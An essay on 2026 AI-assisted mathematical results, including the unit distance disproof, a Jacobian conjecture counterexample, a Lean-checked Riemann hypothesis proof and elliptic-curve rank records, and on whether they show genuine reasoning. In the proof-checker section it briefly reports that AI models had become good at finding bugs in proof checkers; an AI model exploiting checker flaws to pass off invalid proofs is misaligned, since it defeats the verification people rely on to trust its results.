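In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shortened proof and nine mathematicians' comments on the result. The shortened proof works with an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough because the conjecture ruled out every positive value.

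The grid points correspond to numbers a + bi, where i is √−1. The new proof uses larger number systems, in which each number corresponds to a list of f complex numbers. It takes many numbers from such a system and plots only one coordinate of each, which gives points in the plane. Some numbers in the system have size 1 in every coordinate, and adding one of these moves a plotted point by exactly one unit. The counts are then

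number of points ≤ Aᶠ

number of unit distances ≥ ½ × Bᶠ

where A and B stay the same as f grows, and B is larger than A. The number of pairs is therefore at least about n^(log B / log A). If A were 100 and B were 110 (invented values), the exponent would be 1.02 however large f became.

Most of the ingredients were known:

- Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build endless towers of number systems. In suitable towers, A stays fixed.
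- Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a pigeonhole argument, in which many objects fall into few classes, so some class must hold many of them. A version of it supplies the numbers of size 1.
- Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to control the way primes behave throughout a tower.

Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system. The model's unexpected step was to fix the primes and use larger and larger number systems instead. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people missed this because replacing the grid with any other fixed system gives the same bound Erdős found, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of using growing systems, but found them too daunting to pursue.

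People chose the problem, and the model then produced the mathematics in one go. Human researchers later improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Arul Shankar, the chain of thought ran quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. A model that simply followed the literature would more likely have tried to prove the conjecture, since most experts believed it was true.

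How far was the proof from what people already knew? Timothy Gowers suggests measuring difficulty by the hints an expert would need:

difficulty ≈ 2ᵏ + t

Here k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then takes to finish the proof. The hints might be to look for a counterexample (about one bit), to generalise the best known construction, and to try growing number systems with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if it had looked for one. Both judgements suggest that the result was a clever recombination of existing ideas that people had missed for 80 years.

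### The Jacobian conjecture

The second case concerns maps that use polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x²y, to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volumes around each point. If this determinant is never zero, the map never sends two sufficiently close points to the same place. The Jacobian conjecture was that such a map never sends two different points to the same place, however far apart they are.

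Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in July 2026. He had found it using the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The map turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). They are (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). For the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the first formula gives

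(−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

The map is easy to check but would be very hard to find by trial and error. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. Each formula has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. He calls such a map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

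Tao then explains the map with fairly ordinary algebra. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, so multiplication sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic. But if the two factors share no root, it stays clear after a small change which root came from the linear one, so nearby pairs never give the same product. The counterexample comes from restricting this multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional slice. Tao calls it a miracle that polynomial changes of variable turn this slice into ordinary three-dimensional space.

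These ideas are all old, but mathematicians worked out the explanation afterwards, and Fable may have reached the formulas by another route. Who did what is also less clear than in the unit distance case. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. The result is strong evidence against both copying and blind search, but we can learn little from it about how Fable reached the formulas.

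### What a proof checker certifies

Two even more famous results followed. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

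The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it using an estimate that treats each whole number x as having a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to n never differs from this estimate by much more than √n. Up to a million, for example, the estimate is off by about 130, while √n is 1,000.

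Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

1. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
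4. Several independent checkers accept every step.

The fourth point needed extra care because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building one of the checkers used, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false result. Aaronson adds that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several results without one had failed.

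None of the four points concerns how the proof came about. Lean would accept the same lines from a mathematician, a language model or a random text generator. De Toffoli and Duede stress in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a computer can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it. The certificate therefore shows that the proof follows the rules of logic, but not whether the network used those rules to find it.

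Human guidance also mattered much more here than in the unit distance case. Anthropic reports that when it earlier asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis, Claude failed but raised the share of the relevant numbers proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof took months of work with Alpöge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) gives his account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

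### From a correct proof to systematic reasoning

The case for reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. No solution was in the training data.
2. A long proof is correct only if every step is.
3. A system that relied on association would almost certainly get some step wrong.
4. So the models must have used procedures that work whatever the content.

The first premise is secure for the unit distance problem and very plausible for the others. The third runs into trouble once a checker is involved. Suppose a model guesses each of n steps correctly with probability p. The expected number of attempts is

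with a check after every step: n / p

with a check only at the end: (1/p)ⁿ

If a proof has 20 steps and a model has a 10% chance of guessing each one, finding the proof takes 200 attempts on average when each step is checked separately, and 10²⁰ when only the whole proof is checked. A model that guesses poorly can therefore produce a flawless proof if it has a strict checker, and a search with many agents can make many guesses.

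But a checker only establishes that a step is valid. Endlessly many valid steps contribute nothing to a proof, so something still has to choose the useful ones, and a poor guesser would have difficulty doing that over 17 million lines.

The unit distance proof fits this explanation less well. Alon and colleagues mention no outside checker, although OpenAI has not published every detail of how the model worked. If the model had no such checker, it had to be reliable on its own. At 90% accuracy per step and with no corrections, a 200-step proof would be correct less than once in a billion attempts.

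Even high accuracy doesn't quite establish the fourth point, because the individual steps may be familiar. In the theory that treats solutions as paths in a graph, a model can follow a new path made of steps it has learned. Models from the same period gave wrong answers to riddles with a few words changed, so any procedures they have don't work in every case.

Selection bias is another problem with this evidence. Wood points out that a published success leaves out the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous results came from running models on whole lists of problems, only some of which they solved. The solved problems might be the ones that happen to suit AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades in advance.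 That is a good answer for this one result, but the proof also owed more to an expert's guidance than any of the other results did.

Expert guidance is central to Marcus's sceptical reading in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He also argues that the result depended on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in fields such as medicine, and compares it to Deep Blue's use of brute force in chess. This is a fair warning against generalising from mathematics to other fields. But his reading does not explain the unit distance proof, which needed no expert to guide the search.

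Andrew Lampinen draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. He argues that human mathematicians find proofs by intuition and noticing patterns, then use written symbols to check and extend their ideas. Even experts often make mistakes, which would be surprising if the mind worked by manipulating symbols. His best evidence from AI comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a Google DeepMind system that had to reason in the formal language Lean reached silver-medal level in 2024, and a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold a year later.

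If Lampinen is right, a model that proposes ideas by association and then checks them is doing much of what mathematicians do, and its use of association is no reason to deny that it reasons. But a model may rely on a tool such as Lean to do the checking. A mathematician who uses Lean can usually also follow an argument without it, and the Riemann proof gives little evidence of how well Claude could do that.

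### An old technique taken further

Some new results require very few new methods. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 17. The line through two points on this curve, (−2, 3) and (−1, 4), is y = x + 5, and it meets the curve again at (4, 9), where 9² = 4³ + 17. Lines like this produce new whole-number or fractional solutions from old ones, and the *rank* is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to produce them all. This curve has rank 2, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

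Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, breaking the human record of 29. This took days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, while the previous advance had taken people 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. The AI-assisted searches that broke the human record used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). In October 2026, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, according to the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026).

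No one could have copied these curves, since no one had found them before. But the method was already known, and the searchers extended it with more computing and better searches. A new answer can therefore be weak evidence of a new idea. Still, applying the technique correctly to new curves takes more than recalling an example of it. A computer can confirm each claim by checking that the points lie on the curve and are independent.

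### Fifty unpublished calculations

A fixed set of new problems avoids the selection effect because it counts failures too. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval* and kept them unpublished. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent in Codex, got 49 of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each.

The agent could search the literature and write programs, so it may have found a suitable method for each problem instead of working one out. It still had to choose the method, adapt it and apply it without a formal checker verifying each step. The result is therefore better evidence of reliable multi-step calculation than a Lean-certified proof from a large search.

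The problems were well defined and had answers the researchers could verify, so they left out much of what makes research hard, such as deciding what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues note that agents solved such problems almost perfectly but had not yet led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics.
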